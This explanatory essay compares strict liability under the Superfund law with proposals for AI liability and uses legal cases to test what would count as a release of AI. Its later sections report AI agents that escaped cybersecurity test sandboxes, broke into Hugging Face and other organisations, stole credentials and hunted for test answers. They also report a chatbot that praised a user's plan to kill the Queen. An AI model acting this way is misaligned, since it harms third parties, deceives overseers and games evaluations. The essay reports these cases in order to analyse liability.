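# Strict Liability for Pollution and for AI Harms: Where the Comparison Breaks and What Carries Over

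## How does strict liability for pollution work, and why is it proposed for AI?

Strict liability is a legal duty to pay for harm you cause, even if you took all reasonable care. The usual rule in the United States is negligence, under which people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Pollution by hazardous substances is a large exception. Since 1980, a federal law called the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA, or the Superfund law) has made companies and landowners pay to clean up toxic sites without proof that they were careless. Some lawyers and policy writers now want a similar rule for artificial intelligence. Whether it would suit AI depends on how the pollution rule works and the assumptions behind it, most of which can be illustrated by one site in South Carolina.

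### One site, one bill

In 1972 Oscar Seidenberg and Harvey Hutchinson leased four acres along Bluff Road, near Columbia, to a chemical manufacturer. The lease was verbal and ran month to month, initially at $200 a month. By their account, the tenant wanted a warehouse for raw materials and finished products. But the tenant moved into the waste business. Between 1976 and 1980, a company set up by its principals stacked more than 7,000 55-gallon drums of other firms' chemical waste on the land, often directly on damp ground, and kept no inventory. The drums rusted and leaked. In October 1977 the leaking chemicals reacted with rainwater and formed a toxic cloud that put twelve firemen in hospital. An explosion followed in July 1979, and the site manager could not identify the substances that caused it. The customers who had sent waste there included Monsanto, Allied, EM Industries and the Environmental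 Protection Agency.

Twelve waste producers settled, and their money paid a contractor to remove three-quarters of the drums. South Carolina removed the rest with federal and state funds. The two governments then sued the landowners and the three companies that had refused to settle, and won a judgment of $1,813,624, all of which they could collect from any one of these defendants. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that liability in *U.S. v. Monsanto Co* (1988), which has been a leading case on the statute ever since. Nobody had proved that the three companies were careless in choosing where to send their waste, or that their waste had leaked, and the landowners were liable even though they had dumped none.

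### What the government must prove

A claim under section 107 of CERCLA has four elements. There must be a facility, which in this case was the four acres. A hazardous substance must have escaped from it into the environment, or threatened to (the statutory word is "release"). Someone must have spent money on investigating, containing or removing it, which lawyers call response costs. And the defendant must belong to one of four classes of responsible party, which the U.S. Code lists as follows:

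- the current owner or operator of the site;
- anyone who owned or operated it at the time of the disposal;
- anyone who arranged for the disposal of their hazardous substances there, known as an arranger;
- anyone who transported the substances and chose the site.

Seidenberg and Hutchinson fell into the class of owners at the time of disposal, and the three companies were arrangers. The elements of liability do not include fault or the phrase "strict liability". MacAyeal explains in *The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* that courts treat the liability as strict because Congress tied it to the standard of section 311 of the Clean Water Act, which federal courts had already read as strict.

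The government also does not have to trace the leaked waste to each company. The companies argued that they could be liable only if their own chemicals were present when the site leaked. The Fourth Circuit disagreed, holding that it was enough that they had shipped hazardous substances to Bluff Road and that inspectors had found similar substances there. The judges assumed Congress knew how leaking chemicals mix and migrate, and that no technology could trace them to their source. The Fifth Circuit later cited rulings from other appeals courts that reached the same conclusion.

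A successful claim under the Superfund law recovers cleanup costs, damages for injury to natural resources and the cost of official health studies. It does not compensate a person who fell ill from drinking polluted water. Chang (1986) pointed out in *Developments in Law* that Congress had not addressed compensation for victims, who therefore had to bring ordinary lawsuits and prove what had made them sick. Most proposals for AI liability aim to compensate victims, so the Superfund law is a less suitable model for them than its reputation suggests. The older common-law rule behind it is a closer model.

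Chang reports that American industry generated 43 million metric tons of hazardous waste in 1981 alone. A single dump might hold waste that a hundred producers had left over many years under several owners, some of whom had since closed or run out of money. So Congress created a fund, the Superfund proper, from appropriations and taxes on the petroleum, chemical and waste-disposal industries. The government can clean up first with money from the fund and sue afterwards to refill it. Many of the liability rules that look harsh help the government recover the money quickly, so that it can spend it on another site sooner.

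### Who pays how much

Joint and several liability means that each liable party can be made to pay for the whole loss and must then seek shares from the others. It is not automatic under CERCLA, because courts borrow the common-law rule, which divides a loss when the harms are distinct or when there is a reasonable basis for working out how much each party contributed. Defendants must show that the harm can be divided. If they can't, each is liable for the whole loss.

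The Bluff Road companies proposed dividing liability by volume, since each had sent a potentially identifiable quantity of waste. The Fourth Circuit refused because nobody had shown that volume was related to the damage. It might well not be, since a few pints of one chemical can do more harm than a million gallons of another. The companies could still bring a separate suit for contribution, in which a court divides the cost fairly, considering factors such as how much each party had to do with the waste. Fault therefore enters a Superfund case late, and only among parties who are already liable.

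According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (1989), which asked the Supreme Court to leave the judgment alone, the defendants together owed slightly less than half the total cost of the surface cleanup. The companies petitioning the Court had produced about 22 percent of the waste that the site's operator handled. If they had paid the entire judgment, they would have borne roughly twice their share by volume, although part of the bill was for litigation that they could have avoided by settling. That is a real overcharge, but it would hardly have ruined Monsanto. Judge Widener, who agreed with the rest of the decision, was more worried about small firms. A company that had left a few gallons of fairly harmless liquid could face the whole bill first and fail before it recovered anything from the others.

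The rule has since loosened, though lawyers disagree about how much. In *Burlington Northern and Santa Fe Railway Company v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted a reasoned estimate of a party's contribution as enough to limit that party's liability to its own share. The law firm Goodwin's *Supreme Court Endorses Apportionment of Liability and Clarifies Arranger Liability* (2009) described this as a stark shift away from joint and several liability, and noted that it left the government to pay a large share that nobody else would. The Justice Department, which brings these cases, called the facts unusual and said that the decision reaffirmed the old law. Each reading may reflect the interests of the clients its lawyers represent. At a minimum, a defendant with decent records now has a better chance than Monsanto had of avoiding the whole bill.

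### How far back it reaches, and the ways out

The dumping at Bluff Road ran from 1976 to 1980, and CERCLA became law on December 11, 1980. The companies argued that it was unconstitutional to hold them liable under a statute that did not exist when they sent the waste. The Fourth Circuit thought Congress had acted rationally in spreading the cost among those who helped create the hazard. It reasoned that the companies had profited from cheap disposal and, even if it was technically legal, could have foreseen that careless dumping might do enormous damage. The one limit is that nobody can recover for injury to natural resources if the release and the damage both occurred wholly before CERCLA became law.

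The defences are narrow. A defendant must show that the release and the damage resulted solely from an act of God, an act of war or, under strict conditions, the act of an unrelated third party. The landowners tried the third-party defence and lost because they had taken rent from the people who did the dumping.

Other parts of CERCLA are milder than people often assume. For most facilities, the statute caps liability at the full response costs plus $50 million for damages. The cap does not apply if the release came from willful misconduct or willful negligence, if its primary cause was a violation of safety rules that the defendant knew about, or if the defendant refuses to cooperate with the cleanup. Liability is therefore strict, but fault can affect how much a defendant owes. Releases that a federal permit allows fall under other law. Anyone who wants to copy CERCLA for AI has to decide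 whether to include the cap, its exceptions and the separate treatment of permitted releases.

A company can buy insurance or contract with another party to reimburse it, but no contract can remove its liability to the government.

Strict liability doesn't help if the liable party has no money. The standard remedy is financial assurance, which requires a firm to prove, before any harm occurs, that money exists to pay for it, for instance through insurance, a bond or a trust fund. The U.S. Code (2016) defines a "guarantor" as someone other than the owner or operator who provides this evidence for them. Under a related law, the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, those responsible for a vessel or facility must pay for oil spills without proof of fault, generally up to a cap, and many of them must show in advance that they can pay. The European Union's Environmental Liability Directive of 2004 requires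 operators of listed hazardous activities to prevent or repair damage to water, land and protected wildlife, even without proof of fault. It too leaves injured people to seek compensation under other laws.

### The older rule behind the statute

Judges imposed strict liability under the common law, which they develop case by case, long before Congress did. In the English case of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), landowners hired a contractor to build a reservoir. The contractor built it over old mine shafts without the landowners' knowledge, and when the reservoir filled, the water broke through and flooded a neighbour's working coal mine. The landowners had to pay even though they had not been careless themselves. Under the rule from this case, people who bring something onto their land that is likely to cause harm if it escapes are liable for that harm even if they were careful.

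In a negligence case, MacAyeal argues, the court examines what the defendant did and what harm the defendant could foresee. In a case like *Rylands*, the court traces the harm to a dangerous thing and then asks who owned, operated or used it. On this view, the four classes in CERCLA are a list of relationships to a dangerous site, which is why a landlord who never handled the waste can owe the full cleanup cost. This reading fits what happened at Bluff Road, but it is contested. MacAyeal was a Justice Department litigator, writing in a personal capacity, and was arguing against courts that had asked for proof that the individual defendant caused harm.

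American courts apply strict liability to what they call abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous, activities. Blasting with explosives is the stock example. To decide what else qualifies, they often turn to the Restatements of Torts, summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute that carry weight without being binding. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second)* (1977), which Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, applies to AI, gives six factors for a court to weigh:

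1. whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings;
2. how likely it is that the harm will be great;
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
4. how far the activity is out of the ordinary in the community;
5. whether it is inappropriate to the place where it happens;
6. how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* (2010) replaces the weighing of factors with two required conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved exercises reasonable care, and it must not be a matter of common usage. Where an activity takes place and its value to the community are no longer separate factors, so a court following the newer test has less room to count the activity's benefits directly in its favour than a court following the older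 one.

### What the proposals for AI would change

An AI model consists largely of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. A company with a closed model keeps the weights private and offers access through a website or programming interface, so it can watch for misuse and cut off users. A company with an open-weight model posts the weights online for anyone to download, run and modify, and cannot take them back. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that people with modest technical skill can then remove the model's safeguards. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by taking many actions of its own, such as running code or using websites.

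Arguments over who should pay involve three roles. The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it or runs it in a service, and the user directs it. If a bank builds a customer-service assistant on another firm's model, that firm is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the bank's customer is the user. One company can fill all three roles, as when it tests its own model.

Negligence is the default for harm from AI and, according to Ramakrishnan, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. Product liability, which is partly strict, might also apply, but no state's courts have clearly settled whether software is a product. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) think AI could conceivably be treated as abnormally dangerous, but they warn that courts are quite hesitant to add activities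 to that category.

Supporters of strict liability for AI differ on how widely to apply it. Gabriel Weil proposes it for advanced AI, with punitive damages. Henson proposes it for some uses of AI, alongside a compulsory two-layer insurance scheme modelled on the one for nuclear power plants, and would drop the common-usage and place factors from the six-factor test. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, would put advanced AI in the same legal category as dynamite. Kevin Frazier proposes an AI Superfund, borrowing from the statute itself. Ramakrishnan instead defends negligence as the main rule, arguing that it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and takes better account of the benefits to people other than the developer. That appears to be the minority position among legal scholars.

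Porcaro's argument starts from an incident in July 2026, when an advanced model that OpenAI was testing with few safeguards broke into at least four outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. To win a negligence claim, Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI's precautions fell short of reasonable care, and a jury might have to work through current research to decide what reasonable care is. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would have to show only that OpenAI's model caused the damage and how much damage it caused. Porcaro adds that no precautions will remove the risk entirely, and that stiff penalties would push companies to build better safeguards.

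The incident is a weaker example for strict liability than it looks. A plaintiff could cite the few safeguards and the week that passed before anyone noticed as evidence of negligence. Two years earlier, van der Merwe and colleagues had described a very similar hypothetical, in which a computer worm escapes while researchers are testing a model, as a case where the company might well be liable under ordinary negligence. The stolen data was also fairly harmless, mostly answers to a test of hacking ability, while the law on abnormally dangerous activities has traditionally dealt with injury and property damage. Porcaro admits that courts would have to stretch that law to cover the incident.

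Strict liability makes a difference in two other kinds of case, when the company took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway, and when the company was careless but the victim can't prove it. The two sides disagree less about the second kind than their labels suggest. Ramakrishnan accepts that proof can be too hard for victims, and suggests that when a model plainly malfunctions, the malfunction should be enough to get the case to a jury. The two sides disagree more about who should bear the loss when harm happens despite reasonable care. The main candidates are the developer, the user and the injured stranger.

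Pollution law put most such losses on the people connected with the waste, through separate rules that each addressed a particular difficulty with waste. Some of these rules may suit AI even if others do not, so testing the comparison means asking what purpose each rule serves, what facts it relies on, and whether those facts hold for AI. For example, the rule that excused the government from tracing chemicals was meant to keep the mixing of wastes from defeating every claim. It relied on a known site, shipments that tied each company to that site, and drums that still carried some of the companies' labels. A person whose bank password has been stolen may not know that AI was involved, let alone whose. But a closed model's developer may have a log of everything the model did, which is more than anyone had at Bluff Road, where many labels were unreadable by the time the inspectors came.

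## What would count as a release of AI?

A claim under the Superfund law requires a release of a hazardous substance. Both elements were easy to establish at Bluff Road, where rusting drums had leaked chemicals that federal law already classed as hazardous. AI has no obvious equivalent to a leaking drum, and no agency keeps an official list of hazardous AI. Anyone who wants to apply the rule to AI has to define what escapes, from whose control and into what, and then find a substitute for the list.

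### What the law decides in advance

CERCLA's definition of a release, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) quotes in *Definition of "release"*, lists a dozen ways for a substance to get into the environment, from leaks and spills to pumping and dumping. The definition treats accidents and deliberate acts alike. It also covers abandoned barrels with a hazardous substance still inside, so a release can happen before anything has leaked. The environment means water, land and outdoor air, according to the wording reproduced in the US Department of Energy's *Environmental Release*. The U.S. Code excludes some escapes covered by other laws, including engine exhaust, certain nuclear accidents, and workplace exposures for which a worker can claim against the employer.

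Courts have little to decide about whether a substance is dangerous, because the definition of a hazardous substance mostly refers to lists that the government has made under other statutes on water pollution, air pollution and waste. The Code of Federal Regulations' *List of Hazardous Substances and Reportable Quantities* (2023) combines these lists in one table. The EPA adds substances by formal rule, and its record of these rules includes the addition of 1-bromopropane, a solvent, in 2022. The definition can depart from common sense, since Congress excluded crude oil regardless of the amount spilled.

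Each substance also has a reportable quantity, which the Code of Federal Regulations (1998) sets at 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 5,000 pounds. Whoever is in charge of a site that releases more than that must notify the authorities, who can then judge whether to respond, as the EPA's *Reportable Quantity Adjustments* (1995) explains. Who pays for a release does not depend on this quantity, which is why Judge Widener could worry about a firm that had left only a few gallons.

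Pollution law lists hazardous chemicals, so a firm can look up a chemical before handling it, and whether it is dangerous is mostly settled before a case reaches court. Three kinds of event might count as a release of AI, and each would need a different substitute for the list.

| Possible release | What escapes | From whose control | Into what | Substitute for the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone publishes or steals model weights | A working copy of the model | The developer's | Any computer able to run it | A capability threshold |
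| A model gives a user a harmful output | Text, code or advice | The developer's or deployer's | One user's hands | A damage threshold |
| An agent acts outside its boundary | Actions, and the access they gain | That of whoever runs the agent | Other people's systems | A kind of conduct |

### Weights that leave the developer

A developer can lose control of a model's weights through publication or theft. Publication is deliberate, but it can still count as a release, since dumping is deliberate too. The closest language in CERCLA covers abandoned barrels. Published weights cause no harm until someone runs them, much as a sealed barrel causes none until it rusts. The comparison is imperfect because developers publish weights that other people want to use, while abandoned barrels hold material that nobody wants.

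If weights were the hazardous substance, the law could use a capability threshold instead of the EPA's list. A model would count as hazardous if tests showed that it could, for example, break into well-defended networks unaided. AI companies already set such thresholds for themselves. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that safety experts took the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached a "critical" level in cybersecurity. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) said only that the company's newer Astra models "may" have such capabilities. Someone other than the developer would need to apply a threshold with legal force, just as chemical makers don't decide whether their own products go on the EPA's list.

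The way people set up a model also affects its behaviour more than the way they use a chemical affects its toxicity. When OpenAI retested its models after the break-in, it found that running them with ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce their tendency to attack computer infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The models presumably still had the skill to do so, and anyone who took the weights could leave the instructions out.

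Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that nobody can cleanly separate the abnormally dangerous capabilities of these models from the useful ones. Programmers have to find flaws in code in order to fix them, but attackers have to find them too, and a model that is good at finding flaws has most of what it needs to run a cyberattack. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's statement that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws across the major operating systems and web browsers. Whether that helped or endangered the public depends on who got the results first.

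The July break-in provided evidence for this. Hugging Face first tried to investigate what the intruder had done using leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company completed the investigation with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. OpenAI responded by adding Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted organisations access to its models' hacking capabilities for defence.

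That is a strong objection to a capability threshold, but a weaker one to strict liability in general. 1-bromopropane is on the list even though it is useful. The Superfund law lets people use such a substance but makes them pay if it escapes. The AI equivalent would be to allow the capability and attach liability to what a model does with it. For example, a model may need the same capability to check code at its owner's request as to enter a stranger's server, but only the checking is done with the owner's permission.

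### A harmful answer to a user

In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail, a young man with a mental illness, had long conversations with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed, and when he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called that very wise. He took a crossbow into the grounds of a royal residence, where police arrested him. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason Chail acted, but did not focus on the liability of the company behind it.

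Only a few sentences left that company's control, and they went to the person who had asked for them, so it is hard to say what the environment would be. A list of hazardous outputs wouldn't help either, because one of the chatbot's replies was "yes, you can do it", which is harmless to nearly everyone who hears it. The only workable substitute is a damage threshold, under which an output counts as hazardous once it has contributed to serious harm. But then nobody, including the developer, can look up the hazard beforehand, and a list is valuable largely because it lets people do that.

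The exclusion for workplace exposure suggests that pollution law would leave a case like this to other areas of law. CERCLA tends to do so when a harm arises within a relationship that already has its own rules. Contracts, consumer law and possibly product liability already govern the relationship between a chatbot company and its users. A separate difficulty arises if the user then hurts a stranger, because the output led to the harm only through the user's own choice.

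### An agent in someone else's systems

The closest match to a chemical release so far is the incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had left off some of the safeguards in its customers' versions to see the most the models could do. It intended the test environment to be isolated. The main cause of the incident was an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to sell, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, also took part.

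*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models left their environment and were active from July 9 to July 13. On July 9 an agent took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and then used it as a base. By July 12 agents were running code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and had full control of at least one. They were looking for the answers to the hacking test. Most already had the right answer to their own problem from an easier form of cheating, and OpenAI found that the break-in did not improve their scores.

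Hugging Face reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that its services use. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. OpenAI later added that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied some private test data into a public dataset. According to updates to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026), the models had also used four accounts on four other services, including one to store data and one to relay traffic. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it set the command to only simulate the result.

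Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also brought in outside investigators and reported the matter to law enforcement. At a polluted site, the expenses for this kind of work would be response costs. On July 16, when it did not yet know whose AI was involved, the company disclosed the intrusion publicly and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

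An alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. Agents had meanwhile been breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. In the pollution analogy, this is a spill that stays inside the factory. On July 20 OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face's report, and on July 21 it notified Hugging Face and disclosed its role. It then deactivated and encrypted the research model and delayed some of its largest training runs.

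OpenAI's August account also strengthens the ordinary negligence case against it. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent with forbidden internet access. The company already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning in much of its other work, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI estimated that the improved monitoring in place by August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach.

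The incident fits the idea of a release fairly well, because something that OpenAI meant to contain got into the systems of companies that had no part in the test. Entering a computer system without its owner's permission could take the place of the list, and legislators have already defined that conduct for human beings. In KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an expert said that a foreign state doing the same would probably have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Ramakrishnan defends negligence but relies on a similar idea, and would send some malfunctions straight to a jury, including behaviour closely analogous to an intentional tort or a crime.

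A damage threshold would have worked badly for the July break-in at Hugging Face. California's law on advanced AI uses one to decide which incidents developers must report to the state. It covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and KQED reports that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, so the law did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. A liability rule with the same threshold would leave Hugging Face to pay for its own cleanup.

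### Where the boundary lies

Other disclosures soon followed. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. Neither of the two victims it had been able to contact had noticed anything. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) records that in September, only after The Wall Street Journal asked, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May.

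One of the Anthropic incidents looks more like pollution than anything that happened at Hugging Face, because the harm reached whoever happened to install the software. A Claude model published a malicious software package on a public registry, believing the registry was part of the exercise. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the package was available for about an hour, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. One system belonged to a security company that the model had never targeted, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. In a simulated replay, Anthropic found that two newer models took harmful actions substantially less often, though still at rates it called concerning.

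These incidents also show that the boundary is hard to define. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but its instructions put no limits on where they could look for the answer. If the developer's written instructions set the boundary, a developer could reduce its liability by writing vague ones. The model's own view is not a much better guide. At OpenAI, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", while other agents judged the hacking wrong and took no part. A rule would avoid both problems if it depended on whose system the agent entered and whether the owner had agreed.

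Some of the later cases are much less serious. OpenAI's agents read public information on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau in ways the company had not expected. A small Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, where it was marked as spam. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June, but the portal held only aggregate health statistics, and the government said no personal information was accessed. A rule covering everything an agent does that its developer did not intend would include all of these cases. Limiting it to unauthorised access would exclude the public websites and probably the false tip, but the Australian portal would still count. Such a rule would need its own version of the reportable quantity, and there is no obvious unit for it. Pounds do not apply, and the number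 of computers entered is a poor measure of what was on them.

### Spills and sales

An agent that enters a stranger's systems is therefore the best candidate for a release. Its victims are like the mine owner in *Rylands*, who had no dealings with the people who built the reservoir. In July there was also no product in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI was testing its models on its own premises. Ramakrishnan lists such internal use among the limits on the scope of product liability. An agent used by a customer could also enter a stranger's systems. In one of Krook's scenarios, an agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal that its user set. The intrusion would look the same to the victim, but there would also be a user to blame.

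A harmful answer to a user looks like the sale of a faulty product, and pollution law has tried to exclude product sales from liability. CERCLA's definition of a facility excludes consumer products in consumer use. In *Burlington Northern*, the Supreme Court held that Shell's sale of a pesticide did not count as arranging for its disposal, even though Shell knew that some would spill on delivery.

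Shell's case also bears on published weights. A developer that posts a model for others to use is more like a company supplying a useful chemical than one abandoning drums in a field, even if it can foresee that some people will misuse the model. Stolen weights fit the idea of a release better, because the developer was trying to contain them. Whether weights are published or stolen, the serious harm comes later, when someone runs the model. Ramakrishnan counts open release, like internal use, among the limits on product liability, so published weights may not fit well under either pollution law or product liability.

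Unauthorised access gives a court something definite to look for, but a victim still has to show whose agent was involved. In September the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack Canada's national library and archives. The tactics resembled those of agents it had previously linked to OpenAI, but Transluce would not confidently attribute the attempts to the company.

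## Can AI harm be traced to its source?

Even under strict liability, a victim seeking compensation has to name a defendant. Transluce recognised the tactics in the attempt on Canada's archives but still would not name OpenAI as the source. Large oil spills are generally easier to trace than this, but the waste dumps that Congress had in mind when it passed the Superfund law mostly are not, and the law's rules on proof reflect that.

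### How chemists match oil to a well

The Deepwater Horizon spill released about 4.4 million barrels of crude oil from BP's Macondo well into the Gulf of Mexico between April 20 and July 15, 2010. Oil also seeps naturally from the Gulf floor, and other spills had left residue, so a lump of tar on an Alabama beach could not be assumed to come from the well. In *Reconnaissance of Macondo-1 Well Oil in Sediment and Tarballs*, Rosenbauer, Campbell and colleagues (2010) worked out for the US Geological Survey which oil on the coast had come from the well.

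For a reference sample, the chemists used dispersant-free oil that BP had collected from the well aboard a drillship on May 21. In October the survey's staff gathered sediment from 49 sites between Texas and Florida, along with 20 tarballs, and recorded who handled each sample. The chemists extracted the oil with a solvent, then ran it through a gas chromatograph, which separates the compounds, and a mass spectrometer, which helps identify them.

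The chemists were looking for biomarkers, complex molecules that have changed little since they were part of living things. Hopanes, for example, come from the membranes of bacteria. Crude oils share many biomarkers but contain them in different proportions, so the chemists compared ratios between compounds, which don't depend on how much oil is in the sample. They used 13 ratios and left out two familiar oil compounds, pristane and phytane, because these also enter the environment from other natural sources and break down as oil weathers.

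One of the 13 ratios compares two closely related molecules called Ts and Tm. It averaged 1.30 over eight runs of the well oil, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, and ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 in the Texas sediment. But a match on a single ratio can be misleading. One Louisiana sample had a Ts/Tm ratio of 1.29, almost the same as the well oil's, but another of its ratios was 0.40, compared with 2.79 for the well oil. The team therefore used statistical methods that group samples by all 13 ratios at once. Seventeen of the 20 tarballs and 11 of the 49 sediment samples matched the well oil, but none of the Texas sediment did.

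The match between spilled oil and its source also lasts for years. *Environmental fate of petroleum biomarkers in Deepwater Horizon oil spill residues* (Arekhi, Terry and colleagues, 2021) tested tarballs collected from Alabama beaches over ten years. Some of the lighter markers had decayed badly, and one had lost 55 percent by 2020. But most of the compounds in the ratios used for matching had either survived or decayed at similar rates, and a ratio stays the same when both its compounds decay at the same rate. A couple of ratios shifted slightly, but the old tarballs still matched the well, and a tarball from a different source did not.

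This is about as good as tracing gets in pollution cases. The chemists had a sample from the suspected source, the source was distinctive, its markers survived weathering, and nobody had altered the oil to hide its origin. The example is somewhat less relevant to the Superfund law, which excludes crude oil.

### Where the chemistry runs out

Even in the Gulf, some samples were ambiguous. Five sites probably held Macondo oil mixed with other oils, and Rosenbauer and colleagues acknowledged that the similar tarballs might have come from unknown natural seeps of the same oil. Mixing is normal at a waste site, where chemicals from many firms leak into the same groundwater and form a single plume. Many industrial chemicals also lack anything like a biomarker. If two firms make a solvent to the same specification, a laboratory may be unable to tell which firm made a given sample.

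PFAS, the very persistent fluorinated chemicals in some firefighting foams and non-stick coatings, are a hard case of this kind. Several manufacturers sold foam to the same military specification, and an airfield could use many batches over decades. The shapes of the molecules can show which manufacturing process produced them, which narrows the list of possible manufacturers but often leaves more than one.

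Nitrogen runoff in a river may have come from thousands of fields. The Superfund law doesn't assign it to any of them, because its definition of a release excludes the normal application of fertiliser.

Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after exposure, and by then the patient may have worked with many firms' products. Other diseases also occur in people who were never exposed to the chemical blamed for them, so a court has to ask whether the patient would have fallen ill anyway. Courts often look for a study in which exposure more than doubled the risk. If exposure multiplies the risk by *R*, it accounts for a share (*R* − 1)/*R* of the cases among exposed people. That share is one third when *R* = 1.5 and exceeds one half only when *R* is greater than 2.

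### What the Superfund law does not require

In 1980 the House passed a bill that would have left these difficulties to the courts. It imposed liability on anyone who "caused or contributed to" a release, and the committee behind it wanted the usual common-law rules of causation to apply. The final statute dropped that language and listed the classes of responsible party instead. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1984), the EPA read the statute as holding careful waste producers liable despite the gaps in causation and fault that had protected them at common law.

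In a case over a dump in Chester, Pennsylvania, the waste producers argued that the government had to show that their own waste was still there and had been part of the cleanup. The government's experts admitted that they could identify a kind of substance but could not say with certainty which company had produced it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in *United States v. Wade* (1983), concluded that making the government "fingerprint" the waste would "eviscerate the statute". The government only had to prove that a company's waste had gone to the site and that hazardous substances of the kind in that waste were present there, even if the leak that prompted the cleanup was of somebody else's waste. The judge also pointed out that strict tracing would absurdly let a company escape liability once all its waste had seeped out of the site.

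A defendant can owe Superfund cleanup costs without any proof that its own waste caused them. Congress wrote the law for cases where waste can't be traced to its source, so the claim that AI harm is harder to trace than pollution is a weak objection to copying the law for AI.

The government must still prove dumping, which can be hard. In *Wade*, the evidence came from a former president of the disposal company, who was a convicted felon and a defendant himself, and from a chart so cryptic that the judge would not admit it without a witness to explain it. The District Court left the question of dumping for trial.

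Defendants may also try to disprove the connection. The Fourth Circuit concluded that Congress had put the burden of disproving causation on the companies that profited from cheap disposal. The Bluff Road companies said that all their waste had gone to other sites before the leaks, but drums with their markings were still at Bluff Road. In *United States v. Alcan Aluminum Corp* (1993), the Second Circuit later allowed a producer to avoid liability by proving that its waste added no more than background contamination and could not concentrate.

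The Superfund law therefore in effect replaced a chemical match with a record that a company had sent waste to the site. An AI version of the law would need an equivalent record.

### Logs on both sides

Someone harmed by AI may have to show that AI was involved, whose model it was, and that the harm would not have happened without it. Evidence that proves one of these may be useless for proving the others.

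Logs are the best evidence of what an agent did. After the July 2026 break-in, Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It took hours, instead of the usual days, to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials that the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face was sure that an AI agent was responsible, and the software directing the agent looked like a framework for security research. But the company could not name the model or tell whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model with none. OpenAI identified the models involved as two of its own.

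A victim's log records an agent's commands, files and network addresses, but these may not show which model runs the agent. The provider's log can link the same actions to an account or an internal test. Matching the two logs should be far more precise than matching tarballs to the oil they came from, since thousands of commands have to agree in content, order and time. But this works only if the provider keeps its log, searches it and discloses what it finds. If OpenAI had been less forthcoming, Hugging Face might not have learned the source.

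Legal scholars have started to build on such records. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes making the log of exchanges between user and agent the main evidence in agent cases, and making forensic logging part of the standard that agents must meet. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight it committed him to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. A complete log would show the step at which the agent went from arranging access to spending money. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a graph of who and what influenced the outcome, to help a court divide blame among developers, fine-tuners (who train an existing model further), deployers and users.

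Both proposals work best when everyone already knows who the parties are. The man in the Davos case knew whose agent he was using. Hugging Face could have drawn a detailed graph of the attack in mid-July, but the graph would not have identified the developer.

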